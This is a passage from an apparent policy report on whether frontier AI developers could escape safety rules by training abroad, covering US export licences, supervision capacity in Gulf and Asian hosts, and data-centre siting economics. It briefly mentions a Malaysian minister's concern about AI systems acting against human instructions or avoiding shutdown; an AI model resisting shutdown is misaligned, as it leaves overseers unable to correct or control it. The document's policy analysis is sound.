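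Renting creates another problem because a licence binds the exporter and the buyer, and the Californian company may be neither. BIS would have to make G42 write the safety duty into its rental contracts, and G42 would then have to enforce it against a customer that knows far more about the model. If the customer is American, BIS could instead try to make it accept the duty directly before approving the shipment to G42. That would work better if the customer had already signed up for the site when the supplier applied for the licence.

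BIS keeps some influence after delivery because data centres keep needing new chips. The 35,000 GB300s in G42's 2025 licence would draw about 75 megawatts, assuming 140 kilowatts for a rack of 72 and a little more for cooling. Filling G42's planned one-gigawatt cluster would take more than ten times as many chips. Each further shipment gives BIS a chance to ask for new conditions, and an operator that ignored the old ones would be unlikely to get the next licence. But a host with nearly all the chips it wants has less reason to cooperate.

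Host governments may also object. The Emirates accepted security and reporting conditions because it badly wanted the chips, but a duty to give Washington details of models trained there could look like foreign supervision of its industry. The Diffusion Rule annoyed even close partners. Its list of favoured allies included only ten of the EU's 27 members, among them Germany and Spain but not Poland or Portugal. Singapore was reviewing the November rule soon after its release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). If conditions became too unpleasant, some hosts would consider Chinese chips more seriously, though an American frontier developer would have good reasons not to use them.

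Safety conditions might be easier for a host country to accept if they applied only to the American developer. The developer could do the assessment in San Francisco and send it to Washington without G42 seeing it. The Emirates would have little to object to except the risk that BIS might stop licensing chip exports because of the result.

The most serious weakness is that the president can tighten, ignore or trade away licence conditions without a vote in Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) didn't even control the text of its latest chip rule, which it said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Gulf licences followed negotiations in which the Emirates and Saudi Arabia promised large investments in the United States. An official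 could drop a safety condition to secure a deal, and the public might never find out because licences are confidential.

That same freedom lets BIS act quickly. The FRONTIER Act has been in committee since the summer, whereas BIS could add a reporting condition to the next Gulf licence within weeks. But safety rules based on licence conditions would also be easy to undo. A new administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule with a press release before companies had to comply with most of it.

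If BIS attached conditions only to Gulf licences, companies could also move training elsewhere. If the Californian company had to provide a risk assessment in Abu Dhabi but not in Norway or Texas, it could avoid the federal duty by training in either place. BIS could cover Norway by copying the design of the November rule, which requires a licence anywhere in the world for a particular use of the chips. But it would then have to ask allies to accept a worldwide licence requirement again, after abandoning the last one amid their protests. Export licences couldn't cover training in Texas, because chips that never leave the United States don't need one.

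## Can the host countries supervise training themselves?

Most host countries can't yet supervise a frontier training run. South Korea has safety rules in force for frontier models, but they may not cover a foreign company that trains a model there and doesn't offer it to anyone. Norway and Malaysia are still preparing their laws. The United Arab Emirates, where the Californian company in the worked example plans to train, has no dedicated AI law, and Saudi Arabia's proposed law is mostly about data. Abu Dhabi has strict controls on who uses American chips and where, but they don't cover what the resulting models can do.

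### What a host would need

A host government can do two things that officials in Sacramento can't: send someone into the building and cut off its power. To use that position to supervise training, it would need:

- a law that applies to training, and not only to products on sale in the country
- a duty to tell officials before a large run starts
- staff who can evaluate a frontier model
- a right to enter the site and inspect its records
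- independence from the project's owners

Advance notice, inspections and the ability to evaluate models depend on one another. Without notice, officials wouldn't know when to visit, and an inspector who can't evaluate a model would learn little from visiting a data center.

The test is demanding, and California would fail parts of it too, because SB 53 doesn't require notice of a training run or give officials a right to enter a data centre. A company that trains in a country that does poorly on the test may therefore be avoiding very little supervision. The table shows the five host countries' results as of early December 2026.

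| Host and main agency | Law that reaches training | Notice of large runs | Staff for frontier models | Right to enter | Independence from owners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAE: Federal Authority for AI and Data | No | No | No known team | None under an AI law | Weak |
| Saudi Arabia: Data and AI Authority | No | No | No known team | None under an AI law | Weak |
| Malaysia: National AI Office | Proposed | Not proposed | Institute in preparation | Unclear | Fairly good |
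| Norway: Communications Authority | Not yet | No | No known team | For data-centre security | Good |
| South Korea: Ministry of Science and ICT | Partly | No | Yes | Yes, if it suspects a violation | Mixed |

### South Korea's law in force

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that South Korea was the first country to set formal safety requirements for frontier systems. The act's enforcement decree uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as the American state laws, along with tests of how advanced the model is and how much harm it could do. Developers above the threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, keep a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. If the ministry suspects a violation, its officials can demand documents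 and enter the company's premises.

The act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. It is less clear whether the act also covers a model trained in Korea for use elsewhere. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the act covers businesses that "develop and provide AI". If the Californian company rented chips near Seoul and let only its staff in San Francisco use the model, it could argue that it wasn't providing AI to anyone. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to deal with the act when they enter the Korean market, before launch, which also suggests that the duties mainly concern products offered there.

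Enforcement has been light so far. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least a year on fines but refused to suspend the duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is trivial next to the $400 million cost of the example run.

South Korea has people who can test models at its AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, before the AI Basic Act passed. However, the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* judges the country's overall preparations for the law insufficient. The institute belongs to a government research body under the ministry, which is also responsible for building up the Korean AI industry. This is a conflict of interest, though a milder one than owning the data centre.

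### Norway and Malaysia are still preparing their laws

Norway plans to adopt the EU's AI Act through the European Economic Area (EEA), its market agreement with the EU. BAHR's *The EU AI Act*, a law firm briefing, notes that the original target of late summer 2026 has passed, that the responsible ministry now wants to put a bill to parliament in spring 2027, and that the law is unlikely to take effect before the middle of that year. If the Californian company trained in Norway from January to March 2027, it would finish before the law took effect.

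Even then, a company that trained in Norway and sold only in the United States would probably have no duties as a model developer, because the Act exempts development before sale. Some parts of the Act may not be included in the EEA package. Norway's data protection authority urged the government to adopt those parts anyway, according to MLex's *Norway's DPA proposes stronger safeguards in AI Law, ban on biometric recognition* (2025).

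The government has chosen the Norwegian Communications Authority, Nkom, to coordinate supervision of the Act, according to the Norwegian Government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*. Nkom already regulates data centres, and since 2025 operators have had to register with it and meet security requirements. It would therefore know about a large site and could check how well the operator protects it, but it wouldn't necessarily know what a tenant was training there. Under the EEA Agreement, the EFTA Surveillance Authority usually takes the European Commission's role in Norway, so Nkom may never get the main powers over frontier developers.

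Norway's regulator, Nkom, is the most independent. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns small stakes in most large American technology companies, but Nkom doesn't manage the fund and owns no data centres.

Malaysia's proposal would go further than the Korean or European rules in covering training itself. Its National AI Office published a consultation paper for an AI Governance Bill on 10 July 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to AI systems "designed, developed, or used in Malaysia" and would treat whoever trains a model as a developer. Because development in Malaysia would be enough for the law to apply, it could cover a training run in the state of Johor even if nobody in Malaysia used the model.

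A developer could argue that the bill doesn't cover training, because it regulates AI "systems", which the paper describes as operative systems, and a half-trained model isn't operating yet. This argument isn't very strong, because the bill would cover a system's whole lifecycle from early development. The developer could also argue that its engineers in San Francisco developed the model and that the chips in Johor were only equipment. W.Media's *Malaysia to enact AI law* (2026) reports that the law would apply regardless of where the hardware is. That would help Malaysia cover models running on foreign servers, but it also suggests that having hardware in Malaysia doesn't by itself mean that a model was developed there.

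The bill would create a Central AI Authority to supervise risk assessments and investigate incidents. Developers would have to report events that could have caused harm as well as those that did, so they might have to report a theft of model weights even if it hurt nobody. But the consultation paper doesn't propose a compute threshold or advance notice of large training runs. The authority would also run a "sandbox" where companies could experiment under looser rules, and a developer might ask to use it.

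Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, has defended the planned AI Governance Bill as a response to systems that might act against human instructions or avoid being shut down, according to Astro Awani's Malay-language report *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* (October 2026). He told parliament on 24 November that the government was still developing an AI safety institute (Xinhua, *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official*, 2026). The government expects to introduce the bill by the end of March 2027 (The Star, *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027*, 2026), but the example run would be over by then.

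### Who is in charge in the Emirates?

The Emirates regulate AI through general laws, policies and guidelines. *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates*, a guide by the law firm CMS, finds no dedicated AI law in force and rates the country's regulatory risk as "low". A 2024 charter lists twelve principles for AI but isn't binding.

In June 2026 the UAE created a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which reports to the cabinet. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) explains that it combines the national AI office, the digital government arm of the telecoms regulator and a data office that never became fully operational. It can propose laws and set standards, so it could become the supervisor that the country lacks. But its job is also to raise AI's direct contribution to GDP, according to Middle East AI News'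 *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government*.

The Emirates' record on data protection gives some reason for doubt. The country passed a federal data protection law in 2021 but, as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out, still has not issued the regulations needed to apply it, and no agency clearly has the job of enforcing it against private companies. Yet the country can evidently build a working regulator when it wants one. Two financial free zones with their own legal systems, in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, have active data protection commissioners who issue decisions and impose penalties.

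Abu Dhabi, the emirate that hosts the planned campus, has its own Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. According to Akin's *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025), the council regulates AI and sets AI policy, but also encourages investment. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, as the Directors' Institute notes. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and chairs both G42, which is building the campus, and the investment company MGX. If the council paused a training run at Stargate UAE, its chairman would be interrupting the business of a company he also chairs.

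Even without a law, the ruling family in a monarchy could probably stop a training run quickly, which might be useful in an emergency. But this is a poor substitute for routine supervision, because nobody would have to check the model beforehand, and the public could not know whether anyone had.

### The security regime for American chips in Abu Dhabi

The strictest known controls at the Abu Dhabi site come from the agreements that brought American chips there. G42 keeps these chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which it says it developed with guidance from the US and UAE governments. G42 says the environment has physical and digital access controls, staff screening and continuous monitoring, and follows the principles of a US government cybersecurity standard.

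In 2026, G42 announced an addition to this system for Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chain for chips and AI. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* reports that the company plans to verify where each chip is and who controls it, and to use cryptography to track how much computing its customers use. The announced checks don't include testing models for dangerous capabilities.

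The planned tracking could still be useful for safety, because it could give the host something close to notice of a large run. At the speed assumed in the worked example, an H100 does about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the American threshold corresponds to:

10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

A government could require G42 to report any customer that reserved or used that much computing on connected chips. This looks technically fairly easy once the tracking works. But the count wouldn't show whether the customer was training a model or running one for millions of users, so officials would have to ask the customer. Neither government is known to have requested such reports.

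G42 does much of the checking itself. Inc. Arabia's *The UAE's G42 Receives US Approval for Advanced Artificial Intelligence Chip Exports* reports that G42 built the regime and obtained approval for it under Commerce Department guidelines. BIS has an export control officer in the Emirates who works with local authorities on diversion. A joint US-UAE working group on AI also held its first meeting in Washington on 26 March 2026. According to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026), Emirati officials said they wanted to align more closely with American technology and standards while preserving their country's sovereignty over its decisions. The group could discuss safety tests, though its known agenda is broader.

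The United States loosened its control over shipments to the Emirates in July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a BIS rule, took the country out of group D:4 but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips, except for recipients on an approved list. The list includes Emirati government agencies, certain American companies and their subsidiaries, and two Emirati AI companies, presumably including G42. Suppliers need no licence to ship to a listed company for listed users, so BIS cannot use licence conditions to impose safety rules on those shipments. It would have to make safety a requirement for staying on the list instead.

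The two Emirati companies must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, about a week after the example run would end, or apply again to keep their approval. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define the phrase. If G42 moved its legal home to the United States, American agencies could regulate it directly as a US company. But it could keep the same Emirati owners, and the conflict of interest in Abu Dhabi could remain.

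Tight security can also make it harder for the host to supervise training. The US government wants as few people as possible to have access to the weights, and giving an Emirati inspector a copy of the model would create the kind of risk that the controls are meant to prevent. The host could avoid needing a copy by inspecting computing logs and security records while another body tested the model, which for the Californian company could be CAISI.

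### Would Saudi "data embassies" bring safety rules with them?

Saudi Arabia has proposed giving up part of its legal control over some data centres. In April 2025 its Communications, Space and Technology Commission published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation. The draft would create "data embassies", which Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes as private data centres that host a foreign entity's data, applications and infrastructure under a foreign country's laws.

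The idea of a data embassy comes from a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in a Luxembourg data centre, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's consent. This arrangement makes sense for a government backing up its own records in case of an attack, but a commercial training run is a very different use.

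The Saudi draft law defines three kinds of hub. A foreign government would run a private hub by itself, as DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) explains. A separate operator would run an extended hub under the foreign country's law, with some help from Saudi courts. In a virtual hub, a service provider would host customers' content under the law of an approved foreign country. The Californian company would more likely use an extended or virtual hub, unless the US government wanted to run the data centre itself.

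O'Connell notes in *KSA* that the draft mentions AI specifically only in its title, and that the text concerns data centres and the handling of data across borders. The foreign law applied in a hub would therefore mostly govern matters such as privacy and which courts could order access to stored records.

Even if a hub imported all of a foreign country's law, that law might impose no duty on the training run. Suppose Saudi Arabia agreed that American law would govern the Californian company's hub. Congress has passed no safety law for frontier developers, and Saudi Arabia can't give an American agency powers that Congress hasn't. SB 53 would apply to the company with or without the agreement. If the hub used French law, the AI Act's exemption for development before sale would also apply.

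A data embassy could reduce supervision. If the Saudi authorities gave up their right to enter and the foreign government sent no inspectors, nobody would have a clear right to visit. A developer might also look for a foreign partner country with few AI rules. The two governments could prevent this by writing safety duties into their agreement, such as a duty to let the foreign country's safety institute inspect the site, but nothing in the known proposal requires them to.

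The consultation on the draft closed in May 2025, and Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) described it as still under review in June 2026. Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation* reported no sign that the United States would become a preferred partner. In 2025, Computer Weekly reported that analysts expected embassy status to help Saudi Arabia obtain restricted chips. But a chip in a Saudi data embassy would still count as being in Saudi Arabia for licensing purposes.

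For now, general supervision of AI would fall to the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority. The news site AI in Arabia points out that the authority is the country's AI strategist and public promoter as well as its regulator. It answers to the prime minister, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who also chairs the state investment fund and Humain, the fund's AI company. As in Abu Dhabi, an official would have to act against a business led by their own superior to stop a training run.

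### What a host gains from going easy

These conflicts are serious because a lot of money is at stake. If the Californian company rented all its chips from G42, it would pay G42 about $400 million for the example run. A 30-day pause for safety tests would leave roughly $130 million of computing idle. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, owns part of G42, so Abu Dhabi's government would share any loss that fell on G42.

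The benefits of a pause would go mostly to people outside the Emirates, which have about 0.1% of the world's population. If the model later helped someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, the victims could be anywhere. A government that thought only of its own residents would therefore spend far too little on preventing such harm. The same is true of any country, but a home state has other reasons to supervise its developers, such as voters who use their products and courts that hear the lawsuits.

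Hosts have a stronger reason to protect the site. G42 could lose its place on the American approved list, and with it the supply of new chips, if weights or chips were stolen. Data centres can also come under attack. Iranian drone strikes on 1 March 2026 damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings. Such risks encourage a host to invest in guards, air defences and backup power, but give it much less reason to find out whether a model deceives its developers.

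A host could use its control of the site to demand better safety practices. Transformer reported in 2024 that experts expected countries with more computing power to gain influence over AI policy, including safety rules. Brookings warns that a host could use this kind of influence against the United States in a diplomatic dispute, and that moving the infrastructure elsewhere would be expensive. Local law may also let a government compel a company to disclose data or change its operations. A host may well have power over a training run even without a safety law, but it could use that power to get better trade terms or access to the model instead.

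The host's influence depends on who owns the data centre. A developer that has spent billions on its own building can't easily leave when the government makes a new demand. If it only rents chips for three months, it can train its next model elsewhere, leaving G42 with an expensive campus to fill. A renting developer is therefore well placed to resist new safety duties, unless several hosts adopt similar ones.

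### What does the network of safety institutes add?

A host without its own experts could get help from other governments. In November 2024, ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The founding members included South Korea, the United States and the EU, but not the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia or Norway.

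Members of the network share methods and test models together. In their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and compared results, partly to learn why teams can get different scores for the same model. Joint work like this would help a new Malaysian institute avoid basic mistakes. But Meta had published that model's weights, so the institutes could test it without special access. The Californian company's model would be secret until October 2027, and membership gives no government a right to see it, enter a data centre or learn that a run has started. For that, a host would still need its own law or the developer's consent.

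## What decides where AI companies put their data centres?

AI companies mainly build where they can get a lot of electricity quickly and where the US government lets them take advanced chips. For most of them, that is still the United States. No frontier developer is known to have given AI safety rules as the reason for building abroad in a filing, contract or public statement. This is only limited evidence that the rules don't affect where companies build, because the rules are new and light, and a company trying to avoid them would be unlikely to say so.

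### Where the computing is now

According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%.

Epoch AI also keeps a newer list of individual sites. By late November 2026 it covered 99 large AI data centres, with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The five largest are all in the United States and together have 28% of that power. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, owns the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis. It has 1.2 gigawatts, enough for nine simultaneous training runs the size of the worked example. Texas has 15 of the sites, more than any other state. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, is not among the top five states.

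Epoch AI finds these sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, and often estimates their power from the cooling equipment on the roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the list's coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are American, partly because American permits are often available online. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts an earlier version of the list, warns that China's count of three sites out of 86 reflects the limits of open sources. The number of sites a country has on the list is therefore a poor guide to its share of the world's AI computing.

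*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by the Oxford researchers Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, counts the places where customers can rent AI chips, not the chips themselves. In October 2023, the researchers searched the websites of six large cloud companies for every "cloud region" (a group of linked data centres) that offered Nvidia's AI chips. They found 101, including 27 in China and 22 in the United States. But only nine regions offered the H100, then the most powerful chip, and eight of those were in the United States. The Emirates and Norway had no region with Nvidia's AI chips, and Saudi Arabia and Malaysia offered only an older model.

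The same researchers later repeated the count with nine companies. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips suitable for training. The EU had 27 regions, the United States 26 and China 22.

By this count, the EU is slightly ahead of the United States. But *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts the EU's share of high-performance AI computing at less than 5%, so most of its regions must be small. Computing power is a better measure of where a frontier training run could happen, because a run needs tens of thousands of chips working together.

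American companies also run much of the computing outside the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data-centre projects outside the country, compiled from public sources up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total investment value. These shares are rough, because the sources list no operator for about half the projects. Still, an American developer that trains a model abroad may well be renting from another American company, which gives US authorities a second company to regulate.

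### Which factors matter most?

Where a developer is allowed to put its chips largely determines which countries it can consider, and the biggest factor in choosing among them is how soon a data centre can get power. Electricity prices and tax relief come next. Money from host governments matters to developers that need it, and closeness to users matters little for training. Permits and local opposition matter mainly because they cause delays. Physical risk has become a major factor in the Gulf since the March 2026 drone strikes.

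The best evidence on costs comes from Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries. An American site of that size is worth about $10 billion over its lifetime. The table shows how much different changes would reduce that value.

| Change to a 100-megawatt US site | Loss over its lifetime |
| --- | --- |
| Power arrives a year late | $543 million |
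| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| State tax relief ends | $338 million |
| A moderate tariff raises server prices | $172 million |
| The climate is hot instead of cool | $60 million |

Delay is expensive because the site could bring in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Electricity costs less than 5% of revenue under the model's main assumptions. Computing equipment accounts for most of the building cost and costs about the same everywhere, so cheap land or labour saves little.

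A typical data centre project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. American developers often install their own gas turbines while they wait for a grid connection, which can save a year or more. But the American figure assumes a favourable state such as Texas. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a grid connection alone can last seven years.

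The modelled 100-megawatt site is smaller than a frontier run now needs, and the authors had to rely mainly on public data. They also assumed that the owner pays with its own cash, so the model leaves out the value of Gulf investment to a developer that is short of money. None of the inputs they list represents AI safety rules or export licences.

Other cases also show the importance of export licences. Transformer reported in late 2024 that Microsoft was still waiting for licences to ship some components for its project with G42. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly discussed building data centres with the Emirates, then turned to American sites when officials in Washington expressed concern. Chinese developers rent chips in Southeast Asia because of export controls. President Trump's threat to penalise foreign data centres is another political risk for American companies.

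A developer can often take Gulf money and build elsewhere, which makes that money a weaker reason to train in the Gulf. The Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, for example, joined a $100 billion alliance that planned data centres in the United States as well as abroad. An August 2026 case study of Anthropic, listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, also concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing. A host government could still make its investment conditional on a local site.

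Closeness to users matters mainly for running models rather than training them. Cloud experts told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that developers around the world could usually send training work to American cloud regions without losing much performance. Cloud companies had put their best chips near the first large AI developers, and later customers could use those chips remotely. The main exception the experts gave was data that had to stay in Europe.

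### Could American opposition push training abroad?

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They chose restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five communities there, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres outright, and four others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. The 25-megawatt limit rules out frontier training in practice, because a site of that size could power about 18,000 H100s, on which the example run would take about 16 months instead of 90 days.

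AI safety doesn't seem to have been the main issue when voters in nearly 40 towns rejected data centre projects. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. Voters elsewhere have also complained about noise, water and how much land the sites take up.

A ban in one Ohio town doesn't have to send a developer abroad, because another county may welcome the project. Restrictions across Texas would be much more serious. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) notes that the state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium, or temporary ban, until the legislature could pass restrictions. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. Brookings reports that bills for statewide moratoriums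 are advancing in other states with support from both parties, and that some counties already have their own.

If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth of the ten countries in the Carnegie model, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. By delaying projects, local opposition could therefore move training abroad even if no developer wanted to avoid a safety rule.

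Barnes suggested in *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* (August 2026) that big technology companies may look to Latin America for a "more pliant environment" as American voters turn against data centres. But according to ITPro, the Oxford researchers found public cloud regions with AI chips in only one South American country, Brazil. Local operators there have needed a US licence for advanced chips since November, so an American developer would probably find it easier to bring its own chips.

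### What the Gulf strikes changed

The drones that hit Amazon's Gulf sites in March damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. According to Brookings, Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work. Iran's military has also threatened Stargate UAE, the planned cluster in Abu Dhabi. Reinforced buildings and air defences would help, but they are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones.

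Insurers reacted quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. They then tested how the war might change the value of an Emirati site:

| Scenario | Value compared with a US site |
| --- | --- |
| No war | 3.5% higher |
| Short war: six-month delay, insurance at 0.5% of building costs a year | 1.7% lower |
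| Long war: one-year delay, insurance at 1% of building costs a year | 7.8% lower |

Both war scenarios also include higher construction costs, and the researchers stress that the results are very uncertain. But if a one-gigawatt campus were worth ten times as much as their 100-megawatt site, a long war would leave it worth nearly $8 billion less in Abu Dhabi than in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $38 billion to build, so annual insurance at 1% of that would cost $380 million.

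Some developers may accept this risk to gain Gulf capital or customers. Others could keep their most valuable training runs elsewhere and use Gulf sites to serve users in the region. Losing a site that runs copies of a model is less serious than losing the main training cluster.

### What three foreign projects promised

The announcements of three large foreign projects from early 2025 emphasised customers, national ambitions and electricity.

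When the US Commerce Department announced the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, it said American cloud companies could use the campus to serve the nearly half of the world's population who live within 2,000 miles. Being close to users is a reason to run models there, but not to train them. The published terms are mostly about size and control. In the passages that Epoch AI quotes, G42 builds the campus and operates it with several American companies. Stargate UAE's one gigawatt is about seven times the power that the computing equipment for the example run would draw, and nothing in those passages limits the site to running finished models.

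Humain and Nvidia presented their Saudi project, also from May 2025, as a way to make the kingdom a leading AI power. They plan up to 500 megawatts over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips, equivalent to about 45,000 H100s. Those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 64 days at the speed used in the worked example, so even the first phase could train a frontier model as the state laws define it. But Humain is trying to build a Saudi industry, so the deal is weak evidence of why an American developer would train there.

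The cloud company Fluidstack promoted its planned French campus partly by citing France's low-carbon nuclear power. Epoch AI lists the campus at one gigawatt, with close to 500,000 chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that France has also identified sites where large AI data centres can start quickly. A company looking for light regulation would be unlikely to choose France first, but Fluidstack's choice doesn't show that safety rules were irrelevant, because the AI Act's model duties don't depend on where training happens.

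None of the three announcements gives AI safety rules as a reason for the location. The full contracts are not public, and Epoch AI notes that even arrangements between developers and site owners are often secret. A private document might mention safety rules, but nobody is known to have published one.

Reports that "regulation" is driving data centres abroad usually refer to rules other than AI safety rules. Transformer made this claim in 2024, citing regulators who had blocked an Amazon deal for nuclear power and a rare species of bee that had reportedly led Meta to abandon a site. A developer could avoid those obstacles by building abroad, but the Californian company in the worked example would still have to meet its SB 53 duties.

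### A year's delay compared with the cost of compliance

Suppose a developer could avoid a state frontier law by choosing a site where a one-gigawatt campus would open a year later. If the loss grows in proportion to the size of the site, the Carnegie figures give:

$543 million × 10 ≈ $5.4 billion

Developers don't publish what they spend on complying with SB 53, so the other side of the comparison needs an assumption. A generous one is 50 full-time staff at $500,000 each, plus $5 million for an outside audit of the kind Illinois will require. That makes $30 million a year. Over the 12 years that the model gives a data centre, it comes to:

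$30 million × 12 = $360 million

Each day of a year-long delay costs about $15 million, so 12 years of compliance would cost the same as 24 days of delay. Even if the compliance estimate is several times too low, complying would still cost less than waiting a year. Compliance would have to cost about $450 million a year before avoiding the law was worth that delay. A developer also needs only one compliance team, however many campuses it has.

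The calculation even assumes that moving would work. In reality, the Californian company would lose the $5.4 billion and still have to comply.

A law that delayed projects would create a much stronger incentive to build elsewhere. If a state had to approve each campus before training could begin, and approval took three months, the loss under the same model would be about $1.8 billion for a gigawatt. Developers might then pay a lot for a site the law didn't cover. Current state laws require no such approval, so siting decisions made under them are a poor guide to what companies would do under stricter laws.

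### Why the evidence says little about motive

The three foreign projects are a weak test of whether safety laws push developers abroad, because their sponsors announced them before any American state had a frontier safety law in force. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, after the announcements, and the New York and Illinois laws still haven't taken effect. Companies could have been anticipating regulation, though, because California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 before the governor vetoed it.

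Different motives could also lead developers to the same places. The Emirates offer both quick access to power and little supervision, so a developer might go there for electricity or to avoid rules, and in either case could publicly give electricity as the reason.

Even within the United States, AI companies train models far from their headquarters for practical reasons. OpenAI received its first Nvidia chips in Abilene, Texas, in June 2025, and by December the site was running about 100,000 GB200s. OpenAI could have chosen Texas for its power and construction speed, but not to avoid California's SB 53, which would still apply to models trained there.

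Company statements would be of limited help even if there were more of them, because a developer that admitted to avoiding safety rules would invite legislators to close the loophole and might alarm its customers. Richardson and colleagues collected more than 1,000 quotations about foreign data centres, many of them on the reasons for building, but left most for others to analyse. A careful study of these quotations might find mentions of regulation, but it would cover only what people were willing to say in public.

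It would be stronger evidence of avoiding safety rules if a developer accepted a clearly worse site abroad soon after a strict law took effect at home. But Gulf money or customers would more likely explain a large new training site in Abu Dhabi during a long war, because the company would be giving up nearly $8 billion per gigawatt, far more than it could save by avoiding today's state laws.

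## Have AI developers already moved, or threatened to move, to escape a rule?

Chinese AI developers have trained models abroad because of an American export control on chips, but no developer is publicly known to have moved a training run to escape an AI safety law. OpenAI has threatened to leave the EU and reportedly considered leaving California, but it still operates in both.

### How Chinese developers came to train abroad

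In October 2022 the US government barred sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. A year later it also barred the slower versions that Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers. But as Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026) explains, Chinese companies could still legally rent the same chips abroad.

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, gives the most detailed account of an early case. In early March 2025, four engineers from an unnamed developer flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video. The engineers loaded the data onto about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips and planned to train a model there and take it home.

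Carrying the drives was faster than using the internet. At 100 megabits a second, for example, the transfer would have taken more than two months:

80 × 10^12 bytes × 8 ÷ 10^8 = 6.4 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 74 days

The engineers brought back much less data, several hundred gigabytes that included the model's parameters. But before the trip, their colleagues had spent more than eight weeks improving the data and adjusting the training program, because big changes would be difficult once the data had left China.

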